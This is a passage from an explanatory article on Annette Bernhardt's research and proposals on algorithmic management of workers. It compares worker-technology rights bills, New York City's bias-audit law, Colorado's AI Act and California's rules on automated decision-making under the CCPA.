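# Annette Bernhardt on algorithmic management and automated employment decisions

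## Who Annette Bernhardt is and how employers use algorithms to manage workers

Annette Bernhardt is a sociologist who directs the Technology and Work program at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, a university institute that does research for worker organizations and policymakers. She received her doctorate from the University of Chicago in 1993 and, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*, built her career on studying low-wage work. She co-edited *Low-Wage America* (2003) and *The Gloves-Off Economy* (2008), co-wrote studies of how often employers break labor law, and from 2008 to 2013 was policy co-director of the National Employment Law Project (NELP), an advocacy organization for low-wage workers. She came to Berkeley in 2013 and has run the technology program since 2021. Her main argument is that employers' use of algorithms to hire, schedule, pay, discipline and fire people calls for labor standards,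 just as wages and safety do. She co-wrote many of the texts that develop this argument, and unions and advocacy coalitions have pursued related aims in their own bills and letters.

### How data about a worker becomes a decision

Algorithmic management means using software and data about workers to perform or assist with managers' tasks, such as scheduling, evaluating and disciplining staff. It often depends on electronic monitoring, which means using technology to collect data on workers' activity, location, communications or bodies. The two can occur separately. For example, an employer can monitor a loading dock with a camera without using software to manage the people there. An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or recommendation assists or replaces a human decision about a person.

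In *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Wilneida Negrón, a researcher on labor and technology, describes how data collected at work affects pay. Time clocks, scheduling programs and productivity trackers record events such as clock-ins and breaks. Personnel and payroll systems combine these records and link them to pay rules. A rule, a threshold or a statistical model then triggers an action that changes the worker's pay, such as an automatic deduction or the loss of a bonus. No step requires advanced AI, and a fixed threshold that somebody typed into a payroll program years ago can cost a worker as much as a machine-learning model can.

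Employers also use algorithms in hiring and scheduling. Bernhardt described both uses on August 7, 2024, at a joint hearing of two California Assembly committees, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Labor and Employment* (2024). She told the legislators that some hiring software ranks applicants by their tone of voice in video interviews. She also said that retailers use "just-in-time" scheduling software to fit shifts to expected demand, which often causes havoc in workers' lives.

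Tanya L. Goldman, a former Labor Department official, told a US House subcommittee about research showing that two gig nurses using the same app can receive different pay for working in the same hospital at the same hour (*Testimony of Tanya L. Goldman*, 2026). *When 'Bossware' Manages Workers* (Tung, Sonn and colleagues, 2025), a policy agenda from NELP, describes software that flags infractions a human manager would probably have missed and adds up minor ones into grounds for discipline. "Bossware" is critics' name for monitoring and management software. On firing, Goldman pointed to companies that assign work through an app, assess performance in it and can deactivate a worker's access, while denying that they employ the person.

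Bernhardt's 2024 list also included algorithms that predict whether a worker will quit, become pregnant or try to organize a union, and call-center programs that analyze conversations in real time and nudge the employee to change behavior. She wants regulation to cover this whole range, from simple payroll systems to complex predictive models and generative AI. A rule limited to AI would miss the payroll threshold. But such a broad category makes the problem harder to measure, because it includes a lot of ordinary office software.

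### Unequal power and thin legal protection

Bernhardt starts from the employment relationship, in which employers choose the technology, hold the data and decide how to use it. In her account, they often introduce untested products with almost no oversight. Consent offers low-wage workers little protection because a warehouse worker who refuses to carry a scanner may lose the job, whereas a shopper who dislikes a website's terms can go elsewhere. In an interview for *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, an Associated Press report (Bussewitz, 2026), Negrón said that employers tend to try out the more intrusive forms of data collection on workers with the least bargaining power.

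Bernhardt told the Assembly that US workers largely have no right to know what data an employer gathers on them or whether it sells the data, and no right to correct errors. Employers do not have to tell workers about electronic monitoring, and workers cannot contest a decision made with an algorithm. California is a partial exception because the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has fully covered workers' data since January 2023. Bernhardt considered the rights it grants basic and no substitute for the protections workers have in the European Union.

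"Unregulated" needs qualification, because an employer who uses software to underpay or discriminate against workers still breaks wage or civil rights law. Goldman told Congress that federal agencies already have authority over many such cases. She said the agencies lack the staff and money to enforce the law, and the Trump administration has withdrawn guidance on AI at work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal anti-discrimination agency, has also dismissed every complaint that rested on disparate impact, meaning a neutral-looking policy that harms one group more than others. The regulatory gap therefore includes both practices that no statute addresses, such as secret scoring, and practices that existing statutes cover but agencies do not pursue.

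Policymakers were slow to address either part. In *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies*, Khan and Bernhardt (2025) observed that policymakers had typically focused on consumer privacy and the existential risks of the most advanced models, but that this had begun to change, especially in 2025. California went further in September 2026 with a law on automated discipline and firing.

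Besides discrimination, Bernhardt named harms including faster and more intense work, hazardous conditions, lower wages, more contingent jobs, and the loss of privacy and autonomy. She also named deskilling, in which software takes over the judgment in a job and leaves the worker a simpler, often cheaper task. Her list also includes blaming workers for the technology's errors and suppressing their right to organize. A bias audit, which checks statistically whether a system selects or scores demographic groups at different rates, would miss many of these harms, such as injuries from a quota that hurts all groups at the same rate.

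NELP's 2025 list of harms is much the same but adds barriers to social insurance. The agreement is only limited confirmation, because NELP is Bernhardt's former employer and Paul Sonn, who co-wrote the agenda, has published with her.

### How common the tools are

In a 2023 comment on behalf of the Labor Center, *Response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Request*, Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng conceded that the United States had little comprehensive, reliable data on employers' adoption of these tools. The Census Bureau had begun asking firms about advanced technology in 2018, but not directly about monitoring or automated management.

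An estimate that 90 percent of US firms use algorithmic management has since filled the gap. It comes from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) based on a survey of mid-level managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists the 15 uses of software that the managers were asked about. They range from routine uses, such as allocating schedules or monitoring working time, to intrusive ones, such as tracking a worker's location or fatigue, or the tone of conversations. A firm counted as an adopter if it reported just one of these uses, even if the software did not involve AI or only collected data without processing it.

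The OECD attributes the high rates to this broad definition, but American firms also seem to be unusually heavy users. The same questions produced an average of 79 percent in four European countries and 40 percent in Japan, and the OECD's *AI and work* reports that 76 percent of US managers work for firms that provide ten or more of the 15 tools. The survey cannot establish how many employees each tool affects, or how often its output settles a decision. People who cite the figures often leave out these caveats. In the California Senate's *Examining The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on California's Workforce* (2025), for example, legislative committee staff cited the finding that 55 percent of US firms monitor the content and tone of employees' communications, and described the tools as "AI-driven", which the OECD's definition does not require.

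Of the managers using the tools, 60 percent said that their decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. US managers commonly believed that the software reduced bias, whereas European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of users also reported at least one problem. The most common was unclear accountability for a wrong decision (28 percent), followed by logic that managers could not follow and inadequate protection of workers' health (27 percent each). These findings all reflect the views of managers, whose work the tools are meant to help.

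Workers also report algorithmic management, but at lower rates than the OECD found among firms. Equitable Growth (2024), a Washington research organization, published a survey of nearly 1,300 US workers. *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), by the same author, reports that 69 percent of them experienced some form of electronic monitoring and 37 percent had their productivity monitored. Forty percent said that automated tools at least partly determined their schedules or assignments. These numbers are compatible with the OECD's because a firm counts as an adopter even if its software affects only some of the staff, and workers cannot report tools they do not know about.

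*Exposure to Workplace Surveillance among California Workers*, by Mac, Yelin and colleagues, drew on interviews with a random sample of 4,014 California residents in 2022 and 2023. About 38 percent of recent workers agreed that their employer kept track of how fast they worked, though only 15 percent agreed strongly. The share who agreed was 59 percent in app-based work and 27 percent in permanent full-time jobs with regular day shifts, which fits Bernhardt's claim that exposure is greatest where workers have the least power. The question did not mention technology, so tracking by a human supervisor would also count.

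*Algorithmic control*, from the EU agency Eurofound, describes a more recent European survey of online platform workers in which 80 percent of younger workers reported time tracking and 57 percent reported screen monitoring. Such monitoring is probably most common on platforms, so these figures are weak evidence about conventional employers.

### Measured harms and advertised capabilities

The evidence is strongest on stress. Bernhardt, Kresge and Feng relied on a 2022 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled 94 studies of electronic performance monitoring. They summarized its findings as showing that monitoring raised stress regardless of its characteristics, with "little evidence" that it improved performance.

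An earlier version of that analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. It found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That link is consistent but modest, since monitoring accounted for less than 4 percent of the differences in stress between people. Monitoring also had a small positive link with performance on assigned tasks (0.11), which disappeared when employers monitored without any stated purpose. Workers' attitudes were better where monitoring was more open and less invasive. No study of monitoring for training had measured stress, so in that version "whatever its characteristics" did not cover training, one of the more benign uses.

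A separate team, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), reached similar conclusions in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They pooled 70 samples and found that monitoring was associated with slightly higher stress (0.11) and slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10), but had no relationship with performance (−0.01). They cautioned that much of the field research took place in call centers. They also judged that laboratory experiments, such as one in which undergraduates put wooden pegs into a box for five minutes, probably understate the effects in real jobs.

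Both analyses weaken the usual business case for monitoring and support Bernhardt's claims about stress. They do not test most of her other claims. Monitoring only provides the input to algorithmic management, so a study of it cannot show what happens when software cuts workers' hours or fires them.

The evidence for those harms is more scattered. On safety, Goldman cited a federal case against Amazon that began after an employee reported muscle and joint disorders related to the processing speed at his site. Bussewitz described a clinic pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose managers timed her appointments and told her to spend less time with patients, even though she often needed interpreters. On pay, Negrón regards algorithmic wage-setting as established in app-based work; elsewhere it usually consists of time edits and deductions inside payroll systems, where outsiders can rarely see it. Privacy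 losses are better documented. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reported that researchers had logged 121 instances of nine monitoring platforms sending worker data to outside companies, including Meta.

The gap between what products can do and what they have been shown to do is widest for the suppression of union organizing. Bernhardt and her co-authors acknowledged in 2023 that most of the available evidence concerned the capabilities of products on the market, not their actual effect on workers' ability to form unions. They did document that HelloFresh mined employees' social media posts about unionization and that McDonald's created fake Facebook profiles to track labor organizers. At the 2024 hearing, Sara Flocks of the California Labor Federation, a union body, went further. She described a vendor with a "union vulnerability index" and said that 30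 percent of Fortune 100 companies used the vendor. That figure does not show how many of them use the index or whether the index predicts anything.

The newest testimony from workers has a similar limit, in that it helps explain how a harm comes about but cannot establish how often it does. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a report that a coalition of research and labor organizations published on the Labor Center's website in October 2026. The report drew on the experience of 25 California workers. Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the coalition's member organizations, said that its examples included workers who lost their jobs and had no recourse because it was unclear whom they could speak to.

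### Why Bernhardt thinks the harms are avoidable

Bernhardt told the Assembly that employers face a choice between a "dystopian path" of cutting labor costs by exploiting or displacing workers and a "high road" on which technology supports workers, builds their skills and raises productivity. She thinks public policy, not the technology itself, will decide which one prevails. She was writing about the high road before she worked on algorithms, and in 1997 co-wrote an article on the search for one in low-wage services. In 2024 she called for new labor standards, in both legislation and union contracts, and for workers to help decide which technologies employers adopt and how to share the gains.

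Some evidence supports the optimistic half of this. In OECD surveys of manufacturing and finance, four in five workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and three in five said they enjoyed their work more. But among workers who said AI collected data on them, more than half also felt greater pressure to perform. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), workers, managers and works council representatives negotiated the design of a new system. They were able to agree on versions they expected to preserve productivity gains and improve job quality, although Milanez called for larger trials in more sectors and countries.

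In the OECD's employer survey, 63 percent of firms said they consulted staff. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD and has an interest in the issue, noted in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that the consultation was mainly with managers. Mac and colleagues found that California union members were as likely as other workers to have their speed tracked, which they thought might reflect the long decline of union power.

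## 2021 to 2023: Bernhardt's proposed rights for workers, compared with bias and accountability rules

Bernhardt developed her proposals with two Labor Center colleagues, Lisa Kresge and Reem Suleiman, and the three published them in a November 2021 report, *Data and Algorithms at Work*. In *General Comments by the UC Berkeley Labor Center* (2022), they urged the White House science office, which was then preparing a bill of rights for an automated society, to treat workers as a critical constituency in AI governance. In *The Data-Driven Workplace and the Case for Worker Technology Rights* (2023), they presented the proposals in the *ILR Review*, an academic labor-relations journal.

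They had few American models to follow. In *Data and Algorithms in the Workplace*, written for the Labor Center, Bottomley (2020) had listed existing and proposed policies without recommending any. Most policies then dealt with consumer privacy or with governments' own use of algorithms, and legislators had enacted none of the workplace-specific notice rules on the list.

In June 2023 Bernhardt and colleagues, now with Kung Feng as a co-author in Suleiman's place, restated the framework for the White House as seven principles:

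1. Workers have rights over the data that employers hold about them.
2. Employers are responsible for the harm their systems cause.
3. Regulation limits how employers monitor workers, use algorithms and make decisions based on either.
4. Employers must carry out impact assessments that test for a broad range of harms.
5. Workers have the right to organize around technology.
6. The rules guard against discrimination.
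7. Workers can seek redress, and public agencies enforce the rules.

Bernhardt wants limits on workplace technology to be labor standards that bind employers as a minimum wage does, even when an applicant would accept less. Many privacy laws rely on notice and consent, which lets a company do almost anything that it has disclosed and the customer has accepted. She and her co-authors wanted to keep the notice but add limits that no worker could sign away, and to cover independent contractors as well as employees.

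### What employers would have to do

The 2023 comment groups its practical demands under transparency, responsible use and accountability. Bernhardt and her co-authors said that two bills already included these standards, California's AB 1651 and Massachusetts's H1873, a version of the California bill. They considered these the strongest proposals of their kind in the country. Unions and other worker advocates had contributed to both bills and supported them, but neither bill contained the whole framework, which also included, for example, the right to organize and bargain over technology.

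A right to transparency would require employers to tell workers what they monitor, when, where and why. Employers would also describe each algorithm's purpose, data and outputs, and how managers use those outputs. They would explain how the technology can affect employment decisions, including assessments of a worker's productivity. Workers could see, correct and download their data, and employers could use only the data necessary for the job.

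The text of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1651* (2022) turns these demands into a procedure. Suppose a warehouse wants software that recommends which packers to dismiss. Before using it, the employer would need an impact assessment by an independent assessor, covering eight kinds of risk:

- errors
- discrimination
- violations of workers' legal rights
- damage to physical or mental health
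- discouraging workers from exercising their rights
- loss of privacy
- economic losses, such as lower pay or fewer hours
- harm to dignity and autonomy

The assessor would ask the packers which risks to examine and let them comment anonymously on a draft. The employer would then send the finished assessment to the state labor agency, which could demand changes or prohibit the system. Because this software measures productivity, the state's workplace safety division would also review it before use.

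If the software recommended dismissing a packer, a designated reviewer with enough time, expertise and authority would have to evaluate the packer independently, for instance by checking personnel files or consulting coworkers. The employer could rely on the recommendation only if this evaluation corroborated it. Before the dismissal took effect, the employer would also have to tell the packer what data the system had used and supply a copy of the impact assessment.

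Under the bill, if the packer disputed a piece of data, the employer could not base decisions on it while checking its accuracy, and would have to revisit any earlier decision based on an error. The packer could anonymously ask the labor agency to investigate an assessment that was incomplete or whose author was too close to the employer. The bill also gave workers a private right of action, so they could sue without waiting for an agency. The penalty would be $10,000 for relying solely on the software to fire someone and $20,000 for failing to submit an assessment. In their comment, Bernhardt and her co-authors also wanted agencies to audit employers' technology on their own initiative.

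### The case for assessments and prohibitions

Bernhardt argues for assessing systems in advance because this shifts the burden from workers to employers. A worker who sues after an injury or a dismissal must first discover that software was involved and then show what it did. With an advance assessment, the employer must look for the danger while it can still change the system or decide not to buy it. Bottomley supported public oversight for a related reason: individual workers may lack the time and expertise to use their rights, or may fear retaliation.

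AB 1651 required an independent assessor but also let an employer submit an assessment "conducted by the vendor". These provisions are hard to reconcile because the vendor has the most to gain from a favorable result. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy, a Harvard Law School program that supports stronger worker protections, recommends certified third-party assessors and prompt disclosure of the results to workers and their organizations.

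For some uses, Bernhardt and her co-authors wanted prohibitions:

- **Automated decisions:** Employers could not let algorithms or monitoring systems replace human judgment in hiring, firing, discipline or promotion.
- **Personal predictions:** They could not use algorithms to make predictions unrelated to the job, including predictions about a worker's emotions, personality or health.
- **High-risk technology:** They could not use unproven or high-risk technologies such as facial recognition.

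AB 1651 went further in places by also barring systems that use customer ratings as an input and systems that predict whether workers will exercise their legal rights, which would include union organizing.

Under AB 1651's first prohibition, an employer could still use software to rank applicants or flag poor performers, provided that a person independently confirmed the result. The ban on using health predictions may be too broad, because it applied to "any employment-related decision", including decisions about schedules and workplace safety. It could therefore have outlawed a system that detects fatigue in a truck driver and prompts a dispatcher to order a rest. Bottomley noted that bans on named technologies can also go out of date. AB 1651 addressed this by letting the labor agency add to the list.

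### What became of the two bills

Neither bill became law. Assemblymember Ash Kalra introduced AB 1651 in January 2022 as a bill about workplace injury statistics, then replaced that text with the technology provisions in April. According to LegiScan's *CA AB1651* (2022), a legislative record, it passed the Assembly's labor committee by five votes to two on April 20, then died in the privacy committee. CalChamber (2022), the state's main business lobby, reported that Kalra withdrew it from the committee's agenda six days after the Chamber labeled it a "job killer". The Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2022) said he withdrew it because such a complex issue needed more time. The bill had been dead for about a year when Bernhardt and her co-authors described it to the White House as recently introduced.

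The Massachusetts Legislature's H1873, *An Act preventing a dystopian work environment* (2023), lasted longer but advanced no further. It had a hearing in October 2023 and two deadline extensions, then ended in a study order in September 2024. The law firm Mintz (2022), writing about another Massachusetts bill, explained that sending a bill to study essentially shelves it.

Its sponsor, Dylan Fernandes, moved to the state Senate and in July 2026 proposed similar rules as an amendment to an economic development bill. The amendment's text, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3211* (2026), would stop employers from relying "primarily" on monitoring data when they hire, discipline or set pay. That is stricter than AB 1651, whose equivalent rule prohibited only sole reliance and did not cover pay. The amendment was more lenient on facial recognition, which it would allow where security required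 it. FastDemocracy's *Workplace surveillance* (2025) records that AB 1331, a separate California bill on workplace surveillance, became law on September 30, 2026.

### What a bias audit can measure

Most state and local proposals have been narrower. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy observes that they mainly address bias and discrimination in hiring and other decisions. The best-known example is New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing in July 2023. According to the department, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

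The audit calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of the group that the tool selects, and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, the rates are 50 and 40 percent and the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The New York law, however, sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change a tool that has a low one.

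The same arithmetic shows why a bias audit misses harm that falls equally on all groups. In a hypothetical warehouse with 240 men and 160 women, software flags anyone who misses an hourly quota. At 100 items an hour, it flags 10 percent of each group, or 24 men and 16 women. When managers raise the quota to 130, the software flags 30 percent of each group, or 72 men and 48 women. The share of workers who avoid a flag drops from 90 to 70 percent in both groups, so the impact ratio stays at 1.00.

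Three times as many people now face discipline. If the faster pace also raised injuries from 5 to 9 per 100 workers in both groups, the warehouse would have 36 injuries a year instead of 20. AB 1651 would have required an assessor to consider both the injuries and the discipline. Local Law 144 would not apply to this system, because it covers only hiring and promotion.

### How New York's law has worked

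*Null Compliance* (2024) tested the law from a job applicant's side. A team of 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion over whether it covers their tools. An employer with no audit on its website might be violating the law, might not use such software, or might have decided its software falls outside the definition. The study's title refers to this ambiguity.

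Employers can easily claim the third explanation because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that lets software rank applicants can say that its recruiters weigh the ranking equally with other factors. Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

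The published numbers are also hard to compare. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to access an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out certain periods of historical data if it discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino examined audits made under the law and reported problems with data reliability and demographic coverage. Both work for an auditing company that developed software for complying with the law, so they know the process well and have a commercial interest in it.

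Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller called it "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the city agency had found one.

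Some employers stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). A disclosure requirement can evidently discourage use, but nothing indicates that the employers who stopped had the most biased tools.

### Colorado's approach to AI accountability

AI-accountability laws assign duties to the companies that build systems as well as those that use them. Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, is the main American example. In its original form, it required both groups to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions about jobs, housing, credit and other services. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, so the 2024 text has no enforcement record comparable to New York's three years.

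| | AB 1651 (2022 bill) | Local Law 144 | Colorado's act as signed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nearly all terms of work, including schedules and quotas | Hiring and promotion | Important decisions in employment and other fields |
| Who has duties | Employers and their vendors | Employers and employment agencies | Developers and the businesses that use their systems |
| Harms that count | Discrimination, injury, lost pay, lost privacy and others | Unequal selection by sex, race or ethnicity | Discrimination against a longer list of protected groups |
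| Who can enforce it | State agencies, and workers in court | The city | The state attorney general |

Colorado's act came closer to Bernhardt's framework than New York's law did. It required impact assessments, notice before a decision and reasons after an unfavorable one. It also gave people a chance to correct their data and to appeal to a human reviewer where that was technically feasible. Its duties on developers addressed a problem for employers, who cannot assess a product properly if the seller conceals how it works. AB 1651 addressed the same problem by requiring vendors to supply the necessary information and making employers liable for their vendors' failures.

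The remaining differences matter most for harms other than discrimination. The warehouse workers in the quota example would have no claim under Colorado's act, because the higher quota hurt every group equally. Even workers who suffered discrimination could not sue under the act and would have to rely on the attorney general or older civil rights laws.

### The case for narrower rules

Narrower rules have advantages, including easier measurement. Two auditors with the same hiring records should calculate the same impact ratio, and an employer can plan around that number more easily than around an assessor's judgment. No comparable formula exists for a loss of dignity or autonomy, so two competent assessors could disagree about whether a system causes one.

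Bias rules also build on existing law. Courts and employers have decades of experience with discrimination claims, and the same principles apply whether a manager or a program makes the decision. Many of Bernhardt's proposals, by contrast, would treat software more strictly than people. For example, a supervisor may form a view of an employee's personality, but AB 1651 would have prohibited software from predicting it. *Preventing a Dystopian Work Environment*, a post on the labor-law blog OnLabor, suggests a possible justification, that using AI in itself harms privacy or dignity. The stricter treatment is harder to defend without that premise.

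Employers object most strongly to the cost. CalChamber called AB 1651's requirements unworkable and said its penalties could wipe out a small business over a good-faith mistake. The Chamber represents the companies that would have paid, but the bill's text partly supports its complaint. The bill had no exemption for small employers and set fixed penalties with no reduction for honest errors. It required a separate assessment for each position where an employer used a system, so a company with ten systems and 20 kinds of job could have needed as many as 200 assessments. It also required an assessment of any process, "automated or not", that involved worker data, which, read literally, includes a paper personnel file.

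Bernhardt's framework contains the core of the narrower approach. Protection against discrimination is one of its seven principles, and the 2023 comment welcomed federal guidance on applying existing civil rights law to algorithms. The comment also said that impact assessments must cover discrimination and that employers must send any findings of discrimination to the responsible state agency. An impact ratio could be the test for discrimination in these assessments. A legislature could therefore begin with bias audits and address other harms later, although workers facing unsafe quotas would have to wait for protection.

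AB 1651 would have left employers less room to exempt themselves than New York's law did, because it covered any system that "makes or assists" an employment decision. But it would also have required employers across California to send the labor agency every notice and impact assessment, when New York's agency struggled to check 32 companies for a few documents. The bill would have let workers go to court themselves, which would have made enforcement less dependent on the agency's budget and exposed employers to the penalties that the Chamber called "excessively punitive".

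## 2024 to 2025: explanation, opt-out and risk assessment in California's privacy rules

While bills such as AB 1651 were failing, California was already committed to regulating some workplace algorithms through a consumer privacy law, the CCPA. The law defines a consumer as any California resident, so its rights extend to employees, job applicants and independent contractors. It at first exempted most employment data, but that exemption expired in January 2023.

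In 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency and required it to write rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). According to the instructions the agency quoted in an early draft, people should be able to opt out of a business's use of ADMT and get information about it, including the logic involved and the likely outcome for them. The California Consumer Privacy Act also directed the agency to require risk assessments, with the goal of restricting or prohibiting uses of personal data when the privacy risks outweigh the benefits.

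Like Bernhardt's framework, this mandate covered transparency and advance assessment, but it did not instruct the agency to limit quotas, set pay or protect organizing. The CCPA also does not cover government employers or many nonprofits.

The Labor Center signed two joint letters to the agency, dated January 9 and June 2, 2025. Bernhardt did not sign either one as an individual. More than 40 organizations signed each letter, including unions, civil liberties groups and research organizations, so the positions belong to the coalition. But her influence is visible in the January letter, which cited her 2021 report with Kresge and Suleiman and proposed a test for firing decisions that closely resembles the one in AB 1651.

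### How the definition narrowed

The California Privacy Protection Agency twice narrowed its definition of ADMT. Systems outside the definition would be exempt from every notice, access and opt-out rule. A December 2023 draft covered systems that made a decision or "facilitated" a human one. The agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), published that November, covered only technology that made the decision, replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially" facilitated it. Technology "substantially" facilitated a decision if a person used its output as a key factor.

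The proposal used spreadsheet examples to show what counted as ADMT. A company that used a spreadsheet to run a statistical analysis of its best managers, then promoted junior employees who shared their characteristics, would be using ADMT. A manager who used a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluation scores would not, because the spreadsheet only organized human judgments.

In May 2025 the agency changed "substantially facilitate" to "substantially replace". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* records that it made no further substantive changes before its board adopted the rules on July 24, 2025. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), a business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the output to decide "without human involvement". A person's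 involvement counts only if that person meets three conditions:

- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Bernhardt's framework would require human review of this kind in every firing. The privacy rules instead exempt an employer that provides it from having to tell workers about the system, explain its output or offer an appeal.

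The coalition mainly objected that employers would decide for themselves whether they qualified for this exemption. An employer could conclude that its managers were sufficiently involved and then tell nobody about the software, leaving workers and the agency with nothing to challenge. The coalition had made the same complaint about "substantially facilitate" in January. In June it wrote that "even a modicum of human involvement" would now exempt a system from the rules.

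The text is less lenient than that, because a manager who approves a list of names without looking at anything else fails the second condition. In *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains its replies to public comments, the California Privacy Protection Agency denied that a business could "self-certify out of coverage", because a business that used ADMT without following the rules would be breaking the law. The agency added that a reviewer's analysis "includes devoting the necessary time and resources". This reply settles what an employer must do but does not explain how anyone would discover that an employer had misjudged its own managers, a weakness New York's hiring law shares.

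The coalition also objected to distinguishing systems that assist managers from systems that replace them, arguing that both can equally lead to discrimination, invasions of privacy, overwork injuries and the suppression of organizing. It cited research on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Because of this bias, a reviewer might miss an error, but the research does not show that assisted and automated decisions are equally harmful. The argument is stronger for harms that precede any decision. If software sets a dangerous pace of work, careful review of each dismissal will not prevent the injuries. The coalition wanted the agency to adopt a definition from the state's administrative manual that covers systems that "assist or replace" human discretion and materially affect people.

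At a board meeting on May 1, 2025, agency staff estimated that only 10 percent of the firms covered by the CCPA would be subject to the narrowed ADMT rules. The coalition concluded that the rules would protect even fewer than 10 percent of those firms' workers, since a firm rarely applies every system to its whole staff. That conclusion does not follow, because larger firms may be more likely to use ADMT. For example, if 100 of 1,000 firms use ADMT and employ 30,000 of the 100,000 workers, and half of those 30,000 are subject to it, the rules protect 15 percent of workers. The staff estimate still suggests that most algorithmic management falls outside the rules, because it is far below the OECD's figure of 90 percent, even allowing for the OECD's much broader definition.

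### What a fired worker would learn

The June letter gave the example of a fast-food worker who does not know that an algorithm fired them. To compare the drafts, suppose a restaurant chain scores its staff on late clock-ins, order times and customer ratings, and dismisses anyone who stays below 60 for three weeks. One worker has a score of 57 because the system counted complaints from someone else's shift against her.

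| | November 2024 proposal | May 2025 draft and final rules, without qualifying human involvement | May 2025 draft and final rules, with qualifying human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system is used | Pre-use notice of its purpose, its logic and the role of any human | Pre-use notice with similar content | No ADMT notice |
| After the firing | Notice within 15 business days that the employer used ADMT and that she can request details | No notice | No notice |
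| If she asks | Her score, how the employer used it and which factors affected it | The purpose, logic and outcome; the employer may include her score | No ADMT explanation |
| How she can contest it | Opt-out, or an appeal to a human reviewer, unless another exception applies | Opt-out, or an appeal to a human reviewer | Neither |

The proposal would have applied even when a manager made the final decision, as long as the score was a key factor. It would also have required employers to notify workers after using ADMT to cut their pay or to suspend, demote or fire them. The coalition called the removal of this notice a critical loss because workers cannot ask for an explanation of a decision they do not know about. It wrote that workers would have to "magically divine" that an algorithm was involved.

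Workers would know more about the software's role than the coalition suggested, because employers must give notice before using it. The notice must identify the specific decision, such as whom to dismiss, and can't just say that the employer uses the software "to make significant decisions." But an employer may include it in the general privacy notice it gives when it first collects a worker's data, possibly years before firing that worker. A single notice can also cover several systems. The coalition had suggested annual reminders, which would have partly addressed these problems at little expense.

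The coalition also objected that an employer would no longer have to disclose the output itself. The final rules require the employer to give the worker enough information to understand how the technology processed her data to produce an output about her. That information "may include" the specific output, so the chain could argue that it can explain the calculation without revealing the 57. It can also withhold trade secrets, an exemption missing from the corresponding section of the 2024 proposal.

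The worker keeps some rights even if a manager's involvement takes the system outside the ADMT rules. Under the CCPA's general provisions, she can request the personal information the chain has collected about her and ask for corrections, which could expose the misattributed complaints. AB 1651 would have required the chain to reconsider the firing, but the CCPA does not. She could file a sworn complaint with the agency, but she could not sue over the missing explanation because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

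### Opting out and appealing

A person can generally refuse to let a business use ADMT for a significant decision about them. In employment, significant decisions include hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and termination. They also include assigning work, but since May 2025 only for employees. An app's assignment of trips to independent contractors is therefore not covered, but its decisions about pay per trip or ending a contractor's access can still qualify.

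If a worker opts out before the employer starts using the technology on their data, the employer must not start. If the worker opts out later, the employer has up to 15 business days to stop. The rules forbid retaliation against workers who opt out.

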